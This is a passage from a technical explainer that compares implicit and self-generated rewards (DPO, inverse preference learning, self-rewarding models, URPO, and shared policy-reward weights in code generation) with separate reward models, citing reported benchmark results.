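| Reference probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best policy's probability | 0.711 | 0.289 |
| Implicit reward of the best policy | 0.523 | −0.477 |

Both implicit rewards are lower than the original ones by β log Z, or 0.477. The gap between the two implicit rewards is still 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is still 0.731.

Training starts with a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.5. With β = 0.5, a label that favours A raises A's log probability and lowers B's with a strength of β × 0.5 = 0.25. Once A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.134, and a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.366. If people prefer A in 73.1 per cent of comparisons, these updates cancel out on average and the gap stays at 1.

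DPO updates all the policy's weights with a single loss and keeps the reference policy frozen. Training needs no reward network, critic or newly generated responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the implicit reward can represent any reward function up to an added constant for each prompt. Because that constant is undetermined, the implicit reward can't compare responses to different prompts, but a separate reward model trained only on comparisons within a prompt has the same limitation.

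In the main test, DPO and PPO started from the same supervised version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO with a separate reward model. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58 per cent of the time. These are early results on small models.

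DPO also needs someone or something to label its pairs. In Mutual-Taught, for example, Shi and colleagues trained the policy with DPO but kept a separate reward model to score new answers. The implicit reward could rank new answers instead, but Rafailov and colleagues left open whether training on those labels would help.

### The reward implied by a critic

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, apply a similar idea to robots. A critic normally learns that the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Inverse preference learning (IPL) rearranges this equation to get the reward:

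r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

If several next states are possible, V(s′) is their average value. In the PEBBLE example, a reward of 0.8 and a next state worth 10 gave a target of 10.7. IPL reverses this calculation by subtracting the discounted next-state value, 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, from 10.7 to recover the reward of 0.8. For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the critic contains the same information as a reward network.

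IPL adds up the implicit rewards over each clip and trains the critic on the preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta-Reward-Net also tested its critic on the labels, but it used the critic's values directly and kept a reward network. IPL has an extra loss, λ times the average squared implicit reward, because comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point and the critic's values could otherwise keep growing. When Hejna and Sadigh removed this loss, the score on one hopping task fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

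The main version of IPL still has several networks that share no weights: two Q-critics, a V network and a policy. The preference loss and the extra loss update the critics, and V learns from the critics. The policy learns to copy recorded actions, with more emphasis on actions whose Q-value is higher than V. Dropping the reward network reduces the number of weights by 20 per cent, from 348,426 to 278,537.

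Hejna and Sadigh show that DPO is a special case of IPL, in which the policy is KL-penalised and a whole response counts as one action. With only one action there is no next state, so the reward equals Q. IPL can also compare clips that start in different states, whereas DPO needs both responses to answer the same prompt.

Hejna and Sadigh compared inverse preference learning (IPL) with a separate reward network on eight sets of recorded robot behaviour. Both methods used the same human labels (100 or 500 comparisons per task) and the same offline algorithm, with five runs each. The separate network averaged 83.7 and IPL averaged 79.2. Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as equal or better on six tasks, apparently counting scores within 5 per cent as equal, but its average was higher on only two. Most of the gap comes from one hopping task, where IPL scored 74.5 and the separate network scored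 103.0. IPL's results varied less between runs.

IPL did less well in a later test in *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained it on human comparisons of a four-legged robot finding its way through mazes. IPL averaged 16.7, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary reward network and 49.4 for the Preference Transformer's reward network. The small gap between the first two suggests that having a separate reward network made little difference by itself. The much larger gain came with a reward network that can use earlier steps. IPL cannot include one because its formula ties the reward to the current state, action and next state.

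IPL's implicit reward is also non-stationary, because it keeps changing as the critic and policy learn. Hejna and Sadigh found that this sometimes made training unstable. With a fixed set of labels and recorded behaviour, a separate reward model can avoid this non-stationarity by finishing training before the policy starts.

### A policy that scores its own answers

DPO and IPL derive a reward from a network that isn't trained to output one. A language model can also provide a reward by writing a score as text. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 both to answer prompts and to grade the answers.

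The researchers first trained all the model's weights with the ordinary next-token loss on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. For the grading examples, an earlier version of the model wrote a short justification and a score out of 5, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They then ran two rounds of self-training.

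1. A fixed model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each.
2. The same model grades every answer three times, and the program averages the scores.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the result becomes the current model.

In these rounds, no loss applies to the grading text, so grading changes only because it uses the same weights as answering. The program collects all the scores before DPO starts, which keeps the reward fixed within a round. The schedule therefore resembles ordinary alternation.

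On AlpacaEval 2, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 per cent before self-training to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Training on human-ranked examples had already raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent, and self-training raised it only to 81.7 per cent. The average length of an answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552, and evaluators tend to favour long answers, so part of the higher win rate may come from length. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

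The main experiments don't include a separate reward model trained on the same human rankings, so they don't show that sharing weights helped. The later theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) doesn't settle this either, because it analyses a simpler reward, the log probability that a model assigns to its own response, which involves no grading step.

### Training answers and scores together

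*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps training the model to score answers while it learns to produce them. All the model's weights are used for both tasks, and a single GRPO loss updates them. Three kinds of data supply the rewards.

- For maths and coding problems, a program checks the answer.
- For existing preference data, the model writes scores for several responses, and the reward measures how well their order matches the known ranking.
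- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, puts them all in one prompt and scores them. Those scores are the rewards for the answers.

The ranking reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If the known order from best to worst is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 9 and 5, it gets two pairs right and one wrong, for a reward of 1/3. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so that the model learns to rank before it scores its own answers.

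Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model had failed in Atari and in early language-model experiments. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the language-model failure to having far more policy episodes than labels. Sharing works better in URPO, possibly because its main run uses equal amounts of the three kinds of data and the model writes its scores as text, just as it writes answers.

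Lu and colleagues compared URPO with GRPO with a separate reward model. Like URPO, this reward model writes out its scores, and it was trained on preference data from the same five datasets. In both systems, programs score the maths answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths average, separate | Maths average, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
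| The same after supervised training | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.1 variant, 8 billion | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

URPO scored 2.5 to 5.3 points higher on open-ended instructions in every comparison. The maths results were closer, except on the first model. The maths gain on that model seems to have little to do with self-scoring, because it still averaged 35.0 when Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended instructions, so that the model never scored its own answers. Practice at ranking may have helped instead, since the policy in the comparison system never trained on the ranking task. A fairer test would add that task to the comparison system and keep the separate reward model for scoring.

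They also report that URPO became a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench against 83.6. But the run that scored 85.2 was trained without open-ended instructions and scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, so no single model achieved both headline results. Lu and colleagues suggest that adding reasoning problems would improve a standalone reward model too. Without preference data, URPO scored only 62.4 on RewardBench, so self-scoring did not replace human judgements.

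Their other argument for merging the networks is that a frozen reward model falls behind an improving policy. This is a good reason to update the reward model, but updating it doesn't require shared weights. In Cooper, Hong and colleagues update two separate networks at every training step.

### A test where sharing did harm

Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, got worse results from shared weights. They froze a Qwen coding model with 3 billion weights and trained only an adapter, a set of 29.9 million added weights.

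Each iteration updates the adapter twice. First, GRPO trains it to write programs, with rewards from unit tests. Then a next-token loss trains it on the same programs, either to pick the better of two or to repair a failed one. The reward always comes from running the tests, so the experiment examines the effect of sharing weights, not of self-scoring. *StructReward* (2026) similarly reuses answers to problems that include images, asking the model whether an answer is correct and which of two is correct.

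Both versions trained on 311 short Python problems. The table shows the share of held-out problems solved in one attempt after five iterations.

| Training | HumanEval | Held-out problems from the training benchmark | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.6% | 63.4% | 0 |
| Writing programs only | 79.6% | 63.6% | 0.0024 |
| Writing, comparing and repairing | 77.1% | 62.8% | 0.0822 |

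The shared adapter moved 34 times as far from the starting model, despite a stronger KL penalty, and ended up slightly worse. One iteration later, it solved more of its training problems than in any earlier iteration but still scored lower than the starting model on HumanEval.

The difference on HumanEval is about four of 164 problems in a single run, so it could easily be chance. The drift is less likely to be chance, but judging may not have caused it, because repair had a weight of 1.0 in the second loss and comparison only 0.05. Training on the two tasks separately would show which one moved the adapter.

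### What a separate reward model still offers

A separate reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as in InstructGPT, whereas a model that scores its own answers has to run at full size for both jobs. Scoring also takes longer when the model writes out its evaluation. An ordinary reward model processes each answer once and returns a number, while Yuan and colleagues generated 12 written evaluations per prompt. DPO's implicit reward needs no written evaluation, but it requires probabilities from both the policy and the reference model.

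A frozen reward model always gives the same answer the same score. Researchers can test it once, use it for a whole run and then train other policies on it, although the Atari and HalfCheetah results show that this can fail badly. When the policy and reward model share weights, every policy update may change the scores, so a test result applies only to the version tested. Saving a fixed copy for scoring solves this, but the copy is then a separate reward model.

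A separate reward model takes up memory and adds a training stage. At two bytes per weight, a frozen 7-billion-weight reward model takes up 14 gigabytes. URPO avoids this and, because it has no KL penalty, needs no reference model either. DPO still needs the reference model, though on a fixed dataset the program can compute that model's probabilities once in advance. DPO and IPL also remove the reward-training stage. Self-rewarding models can start without grading examples, though they grade better with them. URPO still needs preference data and a warm-up.

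None of these methods eliminates exploitable errors. If labellers prefer answers that merely sound confident, DPO trains the policy to produce them. A model that scores its own answers can also give its own mistakes high scores. GRPO protects against some scoring errors, because adding a point to every answer in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, but adding a point only to confident answers would still reward them. The human rankings in URPO's training data can correct this bias only if they include cases where the confident answer ranked lower.

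DPO is the simplest choice for training a single final policy on a fixed set of comparisons. A separate reward model is worth training when the policy will keep producing new answers that need scores, or when several policies will use the same reward.
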